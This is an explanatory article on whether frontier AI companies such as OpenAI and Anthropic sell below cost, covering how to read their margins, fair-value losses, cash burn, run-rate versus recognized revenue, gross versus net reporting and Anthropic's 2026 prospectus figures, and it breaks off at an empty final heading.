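# Do frontier AI companies sell below cost? How to read their losses, margins and revenue figures

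## What selling below cost can mean for an AI company

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to their models to consumers, businesses and software developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to fund them, have spent more than they earned for most of their history, and investors covered the difference. People disagree about what that money paid for.

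On one view, an AI company that sells below cost is subsidizing every customer. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) compares the labs with Uber and the young Amazon, which won customers with low prices and later had to charge enough to cover their costs. According to the article, a lab effectively loses money on each complex query. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry's finances, argues in *Why everybody is losing money on AI* (Where's Your Ed At) that large language models are too expensive to run, so money invested in AI start-ups flows to the labs and then to the cloud companies that own the chips.

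Others hold that customers cover the cost of the service they receive, while investors pay for growth and new models. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, the data scientist Hadley Wickham (2026) examined the suspicion that labs sell cheaply now to raise prices on captive users later, and concluded that it is mostly wrong for the prices developers pay. A June 2026 article in the newsletter Obsolete, *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*, accuses Zitron of mistaking high fixed costs for a loss on each customer. Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count when deciding whether a price is "below cost".

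### How a lab earns and spends money

Developers use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. They pay for each token, a word or part of a word, so their bill rises with use. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so the lab bears the risk that some of them will use the model very heavily. Contracts with large companies can combine a flat fee with per-token charges.

Many people use AI products without paying. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a free tier supported by advertising and commerce, alongside subscriptions and usage-based API sales. Anthropic also offers a free version of its model Claude, but its *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising in conversations with Claude and names enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions as the company's sources of revenue. Free users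 therefore bring in some money directly at OpenAI, but at Anthropic only if they later decide to pay. For Chinese AI companies, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also lists licensing fees and indirect earnings through cloud services and advertising.

A lab has four large costs to set against this revenue. The first two are inference for paying users and inference for free users, where inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The third is training, the computation that produces a model, together with the research around it, including experiments that never lead to a product. The lab pays for all of that before the model earns anything. The fourth is general business expenses, such as staff, sales campaigns, offices and lawyers.

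Inference costs rise roughly in proportion to use, while the cost of training a finished model stays the same however many people use it. Training and inference also draw on the same broad supply of compute, the chips and data-center capacity that a lab owns or rents. Friar describes OpenAI's compute as a managed portfolio, with premium hardware for training the most capable models and cheaper infrastructure for high-volume requests. A lab has to decide how much of the total bill belongs to each activity, and outsiders seldom see how it does so.

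### Four tests of "below cost"

A hypothetical lab has yearly revenue of 100. It spends 35 on inference for paying users, 10 on inference for free users, 50 on training and research, and 30 on staff and sales. Its profit or loss differs under each of four definitions of cost.

| What the price has to cover | Costs counted | Left from revenue of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the paying users | 35 | 65 |
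| Serving all users, including free ones | 45 | 55 |
| Serving all users and training the model on sale | 95 | 5 |
| All the company's costs | 125 | −25 |

This lab makes a profit on serving its customers but loses money overall. You can't tell from the loss of 25 alone whether customers pay less than the service costs, or from the 65 left out of every 100 in revenue after serving them whether the business as a whole is profitable.

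The serving margin, in the first line of the table, comes closest to what people mean when they say that a lab loses money on every query, but it is an average. Suppose a subscription costs 20 a month and the typical subscriber uses 7 worth of inference. Someone who uses the model all day might use 60 worth, so the lab would lose 40 on that person while still earning a good margin on subscribers as a group. Margins can also differ between products. Wickham finds no sign of subsidy in per-token prices but thinks it occurs in subscription plans.

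Whether to count the cost of serving free users depends on what is being measured. Free use doesn't raise the cost of answering a paying customer's request, which is a reason to leave it out when judging the price of that request. But many subscribers first try the product through a free version, and a lab that closed it might have fewer subscribers. Anyone asking whether the whole service covers its running costs has to count free use.

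The third definition adds the cost of training the model on sale. The invented lab is simpler than any real one because it sells one model for a year and the next model costs as much to train as the last, so the year's training spending equals the cost of the model that customers are using. If the next model instead costs 150 to train, the model on sale still leaves 5 after its own training, but the company's loss for the year grows from 25 to 125. According to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both defended their companies' losses in roughly this way, arguing that each model earns back its own development but spending on a bigger successor hides this. Checking such a claim requires deciding which research belongs to which model. Sevilla and colleagues found no conceptually clean way to divide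 the spending, because the lab used lessons from earlier models in this one and some experiments failed.

The invented lab sells below cost when all costs count. How much that matters depends largely on whether growth would close the gap. Obsolete argues that if each customer pays more than it costs to serve them, enough customers will eventually cover even very high fixed costs, but if each pays less, growth only brings bankruptcy closer. If the invented lab's inference costs for paying and free users grow in step with revenue, while training, staff and sales stay at 80, it keeps 55 of every 100 it takes in after inference. It then breaks even at a revenue of about 145 and earns an operating profit of 30 at 200. If a lab instead spent 120 on serving paying users for every 100 they paid, that shortfall would rise from 20 to 40 as revenue doubled from 100 to 200, even before training costs.

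The weak point in this argument is its assumption that these costs are fixed. One reader of Obsolete objected that it ignores sales and marketing, since a company has to compare what a customer brings in over the whole relationship with what it spent to win that customer. If half of the invented lab's 30 for staff and sales goes on finding customers and grows with revenue, the break-even point moves from about 145 to about 163, so the lab still breaks even, but later. Training could be a bigger problem, because labs have so far chosen to spend more on each generation of models. A LessWrong discussion from May 2026, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, works through the arithmetic for a company with a gross margin of 50 percent. Such a company can use half its compute to serve customers, whose payments also cover the other half, which it can use for research. But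 suppose it will need three times as much compute next year, half of it for customers, and wants to give research as much compute this year as customers will use next year. Research alone would then need 1.5 times the company's current total compute. While expansion continues at that rate, the company can earn well on every customer and still need outside money each year.

According to Obsolete, Zitron has replied that gross margin calculations should include training costs. There is a case for this if a lab that stopped training would soon have nothing anyone wanted to buy, though whether training is an investment or a running cost is disputed. This is a different claim from saying that users cost more to serve than they pay, and it needs different evidence.

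### From revenue to net loss

Companies do not publish their accounts in the form of these four tests. They publish an income statement, which covers a period such as a quarter or a year and subtracts one group of expenses after another from revenue. The order hardly varies between industries, and the SEC's *What is an income statement?*, a short guide by staff of the US securities regulator, goes through it line by line. For the invented lab, with two financing items added at the end, the statement would look like this:

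| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Cost of revenue (inference for all users) | −45 |
| **Gross profit** | **55** |
| Training and research | −50 |
| Staff and sales | −30 |
| **Operating loss** | **−25** |
| Interest on loans | −3 |
| Fair-value charge | −12 |
| **Net loss** | **−40** |

Revenue here means recognized revenue, the value of the service the lab delivered in the period. Cost of revenue, which the SEC guide calls cost of goods sold, is the direct expense of providing that service. At a lab this is mostly inference, but it also includes customer support and may include a share of revenue owed to a partner. Gross profit is revenue minus cost of revenue, and gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue.

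The gross margin depends on where the lab records the cost of serving free users. Some companies treat free inference as advertising and put it under marketing. If the invented lab did so, its gross profit would rise from 55 to 65 and its marketing expense would rise by 10, leaving the operating loss at 25. Sevilla and colleagues could make sense of OpenAI's reported marketing costs for two successive years only by assuming that one figure included inference for free users and the other did not.

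Operating profit or loss is calculated after all running costs, so it corresponds to the last of the four tests. Companies sometimes publish an adjusted version that leaves out items they choose, most often the shares they give employees as pay. If the lab paid 10 of its 30 for staff and sales in shares, it could announce an adjusted operating loss of 15. Those shares are still a cost to the existing owners, who each end up with a smaller part of the company.

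After the operating result, a company's accounts list interest, tax (a loss-making company usually owes little) and items that arise from how the company raised its money, such as fair-value charges. Young companies often issue securities that can later turn into shares. When investors value the company more highly, those securities become more valuable too, and accounting rules can require the company to record the increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, and the loss may be largest in a year when the business is doing well. Sevilla and colleagues exclude such a charge from their estimate because it affects how investors divide the profits and has no bearing on what the products earn. The invented lab's net loss of 40 includes 12 of this kind. Dividing 40 by the number of customers to get a subsidy per customer would therefore treat a change in the value of the lab's own securities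 as a cost of answering questions.

### Profit and cash

Headlines also report how much money a lab "burns", which is different from its loss. An income statement records sales when the company delivers the service and expenses when it incurs them, but the money may move earlier or later. The bottom line is therefore not a cash flow number, as *Bookkeeping Kit For Dummies* points out. Companies report when money comes in and goes out in a separate statement of cash flows.

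The invented lab's net loss of 40 includes a fair-value charge of 12 and 10 of pay in shares, neither of which used cash. If customers also paid 5 in advance for subscriptions that run into the following year, the lab has that cash but cannot yet count it as revenue. The business therefore used 13 in cash, about a third of its net loss.

If the lab also buys servers for 30 on the last day of the year, its total cash outflow rises to 43, but its loss does not change. The expense appears later as depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life, so servers that last five years add 6 a year. If the lab had rented the same servers, the rent would have appeared as an expense each month. Two labs with identical customers and prices can therefore burn very different amounts of cash in the same year because one buys its hardware and the other rents it. Cash determines how soon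 a company must go back to its investors, but it is poor evidence about the company's prices.

### When investor money is a subsidy

Nobody can trace an investor's dollar to a particular chip or salary, but working out how the loss would change if some customers left shows who is paying for whom. If a tenth of the invented lab's paying users left, revenue would fall by 10 and the cost of serving them by 3.5, so the operating loss would grow from 25 to 31.5. Those customers were helping to pay for the rest of the company. At the lab that spends 120 to serve every 100 of revenue, the same departure would reduce the loss by 2. "Subsidy" is the right word in that case, because investors were paying part of the cost of serving those customers.

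Free users receive a subsidy on any definition, unless advertising covers the cost of serving them. That subsidy can come from paying customers rather than investors. In the invented lab, the 65 left over from paying customers is more than six times the 10 spent on free users.

A subsidy can also be an investment. Investors who pay for cheap rides or cheap tokens may expect customers to stay when the price goes up, which makes the subsidy a marketing expense for them. Spending on the next model is more plainly an investment, since most of the people it will serve haven't bought anything yet. Sevilla and colleagues note that investors in fast-growing technology companies routinely accept losses at this stage because they believe a company that has captured its market will find a way to profit from it. The investors may be wrong, and a bad investment can look very like a subsidy afterwards.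 If a model's customers never pay back the cost of training it, investors will have covered part of the cost of what those customers used. For this reason, Wickham, writing about the Chinese company Moonshot AI, accepts that one could fairly call investor-funded training a subsidy.

Finally, a lab's serving cost depends on what its suppliers charge. Axios reports that labs get compute at a discount through partnerships with their suppliers. The discount may reflect only the size of the order. But if a cloud company rents out chips for less than they cost it, the lab can earn a good margin on each customer while the cloud company's shareholders cover part of the cost of serving that customer.

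## How AI companies count revenue

Margins are a share of revenue, so two labs that count revenue differently can show different margins on identical sales. Labs also announce revenue in more than one form. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw and Mills (2026) cites in *Scoop*. The company put its "run-rate revenue" at the end of that year at about $9 billion, which is roughly what it would take in over a year if every month matched the latest one.

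### Recognized revenue

Recognized revenue counts only service already delivered. If a customer pays $240 on December 1 for a one-year chatbot subscription, the company records $20 of revenue that month. The other $220 goes on the balance sheet as deferred revenue, a liability that shrinks as the company delivers the remaining service. If a developer buys $1,000 of API credit and uses $300 of it by the end of the quarter, the company records $300 of revenue.

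Accounting rules govern this figure and auditors check it every year, so it is the most reliable number a lab can give, but at a fast-growing company it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Adding the second half of 2025 gives just under $20 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. By then the run rate was somewhere between May's $47 billion and July's $65 billion, more than twice the past year's revenue.

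### Run-rate revenue

Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, scales recent sales up to a year. No rule sets how long the sales period must be. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that it can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. Some companies instead add up the value of their contracts for the next twelve months, according to 董 in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

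Suppose a company takes in 10 in January and its revenue grows by 10 percent a month. It takes in 28.5 in December and 214 over the whole year, but its December run rate, which is that month's revenue times 12, is 342. The company will take in 342 the following year if growth stops in December, and less if customers leave. The run rate is a forecast that assumes no change, and the faster a company has been growing, the further its run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year.

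The labs' figures show gaps of this size. The OpenAI figure for 2025 comes from audited accounts made public by Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, and the 2026 forecasts come from unnamed people cited by Bloomberg.

| Company and year | Recognized revenue | Run rate near the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion (prospectus) | about $9 billion (company statement) |
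| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion (leaked audited accounts) | more than $20 billion (press report) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $35 billion (forecast, unnamed sources) | $70 billion or more (forecast, unnamed sources) |

Annualized revenue is easy to misread, and small choices in how it is calculated change it by billions of dollars. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared the attention it gets to studying a kindergartner's report card, 董 writes. That seems too harsh when a company is now many times the size shown in its last annual accounts.

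OpenAI, for example, multiplies sales from its most recent four weeks by 12, according to Where's Your Ed At. That covers only 48 weeks, so the method makes the company look smaller by leaving out four weeks of sales. Multiplying by 13 instead would raise OpenAI's figure from $50 billion to about $54 billion.

The method also projects subscriptions and API use in the same way. Subscribers keep paying until they cancel, but a developer who finishes a large job may buy almost nothing the next month. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous consultant's story, first reported by Axios, of a client that spent $500 million in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. The client presumably set limits soon afterwards, but Willison points out that multiplying that month's spending by 12 would add $6 billion to a run rate.

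### Anthropic's run rates against its accounts

Once a company reports recognized revenue by quarter, outsiders can check its run rates against that revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion in May 2026, $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Its recognized revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $16.956 billion in the third. Run rates are annualized, so the quarterly figures have to be multiplied by four to compare them.

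| Figure | Annual pace |
|---|---|
| Run rate, May | $47 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue × 4 | $46.2 billion |
| Run rate, July | $65 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate, October | $80 billion |

The figures agree well. A quarter's revenue reflects the average pace over three months, which for a steadily growing company is close to the pace at the middle of the quarter. The May run rate, from the middle of the second quarter, is within 2 percent of that quarter's annualized revenue. The $67.8 billion figure is a little above July's pace, as expected for mid-August.

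This check also settles an argument from August. When Bloomberg reported the $65 billion, from one of Anthropic's routine updates to investors, many people thought it was too low. According to 北向牧风's *Anthropic ARR 650亿引多方解读分歧，机构称增速放缓论据不足*, a second Wallstreetcn article, firms that track spending had estimated $70 billion to $80 billion, and a popular investment podcast had said more than $80 billion. Analysts at the bank Jefferies could not tell whether the company's number was gross or net of its partners' share, or whether people were comparing an annualized week with a 28-day average. If the pace had been $80 billion through August and September, third-quarter revenue would have been nearly $19 billion, even with July at the lower rate, but it was about $17 billion.

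Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth slowed in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used an early third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion and called the 45 percent rise over three months "not good growth".

### Contracts not yet earned

A company can also cite its backlog, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but that it has not yet earned. If a bank signs a three-year contract worth $30 million, the lab recognizes no revenue at signing. The $30 million goes into the backlog and moves into revenue as the lab delivers the service. A backlog is better evidence of future sales than a run rate, provided the customer has to pay.

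A contract's headline value can far exceed the revenue it guarantees, because the customer can often cancel. For example, Anthropic is the customer in a large contract with SpaceX. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus as described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A year of the contract is worth $15 billion to SpaceX, but at any moment SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion.

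Anthropic's own customers may be even freer to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's obligations to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. Before the filing, an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* had said investors would want to know what share of usage was under contractual commitment. A lab with a high run rate but little committed usage has little guarantee that its revenue will continue from month to month.

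### Gross and net reporting

Customers can buy many AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. The AI company can report these sales gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, or net, counting only what it receives as revenue.

Under accounting rules, whether a company books the full price of a sale or only its commission depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that buys hotel rooms and resells them at its own risk is the principal and books the full price, while a website that arranges a stay on the hotel's behalf is an agent and books its commission. For AI sales, the accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026), the answer depends on who controls the relationship with the client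 and who is responsible for delivering the product. She said two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

Anthropic considers itself the principal when it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It books those sales gross and lists the partners' share under sales and marketing (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). By contrast, OpenAI treated Microsoft as the provider for sales through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and recorded only its own cut, about 20 cents of each dollar. Those payments ended around April 2026, when the two companies revised their agreement (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*).

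As a hypothetical example of the effect on margins, a customer pays $100 through a reseller that keeps $25, and the lab spends $40 on inference.

| | Gross, reseller's share as a sales expense | Gross, reseller's share in cost of revenue | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $75 |
| Cost of revenue | $40 | $65 | $40 |
| Gross profit | $60 | $35 | $35 |
| **Gross margin** | **60%** | **35%** | **about 47%** |
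| Sales expense | $25 | – | – |
| **Profit on the sale** | **$35** | **$35** | **$35** |

The lab makes $35 under each method, but its gross margin can be 60, 47 or 35 percent. The first column is Anthropic's method as Patience describes it, and it gives the highest margin. It can also give a positive gross margin on a sale that loses money. If inference cost $80 instead of $40, the lab would lose $5 on the sale, but its gross margin would still be 20 percent under this method. Under net reporting, it would be about minus 7 percent.

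Net reporting can also make a lab's gross margin look better. If the reseller runs the model on its own servers and pays for the inference, the lab has almost no costs to subtract from its share of the sale, so its gross margin on that sale approaches 100 percent.

For Anthropic, the effect on total revenue seems modest. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that net reporting would lower the figure by 6 to 10 percent. Wallstreetcn reported, in a headline listed beside the article by 董, that 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google and that 16 cents of each dollar goes to them. If the 16 cents applies to sales through those two companies, their cut is about 7.5 percent of all revenue, which is within the range given to Axios. In August, Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion. A reduction of 6 to 10 percent would narrow that $25 billion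 gap by about $4 billion to $6.5 billion, leaving Anthropic ahead.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In October 2026 a dispute over this kind of adjustment moved stock markets. On September 29, Mills had reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion, up more than 70 percent since the start of July. CNBC's figure was $68 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times cited documents shared with OpenAI's backers that put the run rate at the end of September near $50 billion. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent that day and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, fell 8 percent, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

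The most common explanation for the difference is that the two figures define revenue differently. Timing cannot explain it, because both figures are for roughly the same date. According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), the $70 billion figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. A source likewise told Wheatley's outlet that the higher figure included partners' gross revenue and the lower one was net.

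The Information gave a different explanation. It reported that an unnamed investor had estimated the higher figure after Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have applied that growth to the wrong starting figure. In mid-August, press reports put the run rate at just over $40 billion, and $40 billion plus 70 percent is $68 billion. But Friar's 70 percent started from the end of June. If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June and, with steady growth, about $38 billion by mid-August. Adding the whole quarter's growth to the August figure would count the first six weeks of growth twice. No report confirms that the investor did this, and both explanations could be partly true.

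The grossing-up explanation also has a weakness. It requires partners to have kept about $20 billion a year from sales of OpenAI's models. If much of that was Azure revenue, the adjusted figure included sales that had earned OpenAI nothing since the spring. That would not match Anthropic's method, which adds back a partner's cut only on sales that also bring in money for Anthropic.

The $50 billion run rate is the better figure for what OpenAI itself earns, because it fits the company's recognized revenue more closely. The forecasting firm FutureSearch cites a headline that put third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion. If the run rate climbed from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, revenue would be a little under $10 billion. If it climbed from $41 billion to $70 billion, revenue would be nearly $14 billion. The $70 billion was an outside estimate that used a broader definition,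 and it may also have been faulty.

Reports conflict on who first gave investors the higher number. The Financial Times reported that it came from investors' own attempts at a comparison, and a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. According to The Information, OpenAI had not disputed the higher figures when they appeared. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg in October, but unnamed people made its case the next day, telling Bloomberg that the company expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

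That now looks unlikely. Forlini relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20 percent below OpenAI's internal expectations. To reach $70 billion, it would have to grow 40 percent in December alone. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter but declined to explain how it calculates the overall figure.

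### Who the revenue comes from

Two labs that report the same revenue, counted the same way, can still differ in how secure that revenue is. If five customers supply 40 percent of a lab's sales, each can demand a discount, and the lab could not quickly replace the loss of one, even with thousands of small customers. Outsiders may learn little about this even from a prospectus because, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, a company can disclose that one customer accounts for a tenth of its sales without naming that customer.

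Anthropic's published customer counts show almost nothing about how much of its revenue comes from its five largest customers. Patience reports that by early April 2026 more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic. A thousand customers at just over $1 million each would account for only about $1 billion of its run rate, which was then $30 billion. The 47 percent that depends on Amazon and Google is a different kind of concentration. Those sales may come from many separate customers, but Amazon and Google control the route to them, and both also invest in Anthropic.

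Some revenue comes from customers who should not have had access. A lab may discover that a customer was reselling its model in a country it doesn't serve, or collecting answers in bulk to train a competing model. After the lab closes the account, its revenue for the past quarter normally still includes what the customer paid, because the lab delivered the service. A run rate based on that quarter is then too high, and because such customers can be very heavy users, a few of them could raise it noticeably.

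Sales to a lab's own investors should be counted separately. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from two investors, Microsoft ($303 million) and the Japanese group SoftBank ($867 million). Zitron's own figure for SoftBank is $862 million. Without these sales, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $11.9 billion.

An investor can be an ordinary customer, and the accounts don't show whether either company bought more than it needed, but investors have a clear incentive to do so. The lab gets the same cash whether an investor spends $10 million on shares or on tokens, but only the token purchase counts as revenue. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about twenty times its run rate. At that ratio, each extra dollar of yearly sales supports twenty dollars of valuation, part of which belongs to the investor who bought the tokens.

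### Questions to ask of a revenue figure

- Has the company already delivered the service, or is the figure a projection or a signed contract?
- If it is a run rate, what period does it start from, and what did the company multiply it by?
- Who worked it out? A filed account, a company statement and an investor's estimate deserve different amounts of trust.
- Does it include the share that resellers keep? If so, does that share appear in cost of revenue or further down, where it leaves the gross margin untouched?
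- How much of it must customers pay even if they stop using the service?
- How much comes from the five largest customers, from the company's own investors and from accounts it has since closed?
- Does a quarter of the run rate roughly match the recognized revenue of the quarter around it? If it doesn't, one of the earlier answers is probably wrong.

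## What Anthropic's filed accounts show

Anthropic first made its accounts public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Its prospectus of October 26, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), included results through June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter.

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than those from a leak or an interview. But the cover page states that US regulators don't vouch for the numbers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the annual accounts are audited but the 2026 results are not.

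### Revenue and compute by quarter

The largest cost in the accounts is compute and infrastructure. This expense includes training new models as well as serving customers (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Anthropic divides revenue by this expense and calls the result compute efficiency. A ratio of 2 means the company took in two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute.

Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, and from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and an asterisk marks a figure calculated from Anthropic's totals, growth rates and ratios.

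| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94* | $2.51 | loss | negative |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39* | $1.76* | loss | negative |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05* | $1.48* | loss | negative* |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04* | about 3.0* | about $1.47* | loss | negative* |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39* | $0.72* | −1.67* | about −12%* |
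| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56* | $0.48 | 0.97 | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | −0.57 | 15% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion and an adjusted margin of minus 159 percent. The fourth-quarter compute figure is approximate because *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives that quarter's ratio as both 0.67 and 0.69.

Anthropic's compute costs fell from $2.51 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue in five quarters, partly because the company typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in any one quarter are largely fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 144 percent while compute costs rose 64 percent, and the extra sales produced the company's first operating profit. The ratio doesn't show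 how much of the improvement came from cheaper inference and how much from spreading training costs over more sales.

Fixed costs also make the profit sensitive to small losses of revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If it had closed all those accounts before the second quarter and still paid for the same capacity, it would have lost most of that quarter's $974 million profit.

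### The $80.7 billion net loss

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans from investors that will turn into shares.

Suppose a company worth 10,000 borrows 100 through a note that will convert into 1 percent of its shares. The company records a debt of 100. If its value then rises to 25,000, the promised shares are worth 250, so under fair-value accounting it raises the debt to 250 and books the increase of 150 as a loss. It pays no cash for this loss. When the note converts, the company hands over the shares and the debt disappears, so the revaluations end.

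Anthropic's valuation rose by about the same proportion, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. The first-half accounts contain these items:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.69 |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Fair-value charge on note purchase agreements | about −8.8 |
| Interest and other items (the remainder) | about +1.1 |
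| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

The two fair-value charges add up to slightly more than the net loss. Without them, Anthropic would have reported a profit of about $0.4 billion, because interest on its cash exceeded its operating loss.

Parekh cites a calculation by The Information that removes only the first fair-value charge, of $72.4 billion, and leaves a loss of $8.4 billion. Most of that remaining loss is the second fair-value charge, which Anthropic booked under other expenses. The $8.4 billion is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's losses were growing fast, even though it is a little more than the $7.7 billion loss for all of 2025.

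The same rise in value appears as a gain in investors' accounts. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Cape Fear Advisors describe the investor's gain as the issuer's charge. The two don't match exactly, because $12.3 billion of Amazon's gain came mainly from preferred stock, and a company doesn't normally book a loss when its own shares become more valuable.

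The charge does reflect a real cost to Anthropic's earlier shareholders, who would have given up a smaller part of the company if it had raised the same money later. But the charge would have been close to zero if Anthropic's valuation had stayed flat, even with the same prices and computing bills.

Revaluing these instruments also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Mowshowitz treats the notes as already converted in practice and so regards Anthropic as profitable. Treating the notes this way is reasonable when assessing the charge, but the operating result needs a separate check.

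### From operating loss to adjusted profit

Anthropic reported an operating loss in the third quarter but an adjusted operating profit, which excludes pay and donations made in shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) gives both amounts.

| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.57 | −3% |
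| Pay in shares | +1.07 | +6% |
| Donations in shares | +1.96 | +12% |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **2.46** | **15%** |

Excluding share-based pay is hard to justify when judging whether Anthropic covers all its costs. Without the shares, Anthropic would have to offer employees more cash or lose staff. The expense also recurs every quarter.

The case for leaving out the donations is stronger. Nearly all of the $1.96 billion comes from a program in which Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity with company shares. The amount depends on how much employees give and has little to do with running models. The match would count as pay if people took jobs partly because of it, but a charge of this size in one quarter is a poor guide to future costs.

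If you count pay in shares as a cost but leave out the donations, the third-quarter profit was about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. The second quarter's operating margin was also 8 percent before any adjustment. If that quarter's costs also included donations, leaving them out would make its margin somewhat higher.

None of these adjustments removes the cost of training. The 15 percent is what remained after Anthropic had paid for all its compute, including the compute used for models it had not yet released, so it can't be compared with a margin that counts only inference costs.

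### Why the third-quarter margin fell

The donations helped turn an operating profit into a loss. The adjusted margin, which excludes them, fell from 19 to 15 percent because of the cost of compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, and that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity booked for several years. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds what it has secured for the long term, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.

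Short-term capacity made up about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute expense. Anthropic did not say how much extra it paid for this capacity. At the second quarter's rate of 48 cents per dollar of revenue, compute would have cost about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less than it did. The extra cost explains the whole decline only if the short-term capacity was about 50 percent more expensive than the same capacity under long contracts. If the premium was smaller, Anthropic also used more compute for each dollar of revenue, perhaps for training. Price cuts and contract discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, also raised compute expense per dollar of revenue.

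Compute costs rose by 10 cents per dollar of revenue, but the adjusted margin fell by only about 4 points because the other costs in the adjusted figure, including staff and sales, grew more slowly than revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that adjusted profit still rose slightly in dollars.

Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Until then, extra demand costs more to serve than average. Between the second and third quarters, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and compute expense by $4.3 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with 80 cents of additional compute expense, up from 32 cents the quarter before.

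### Where the cash came from

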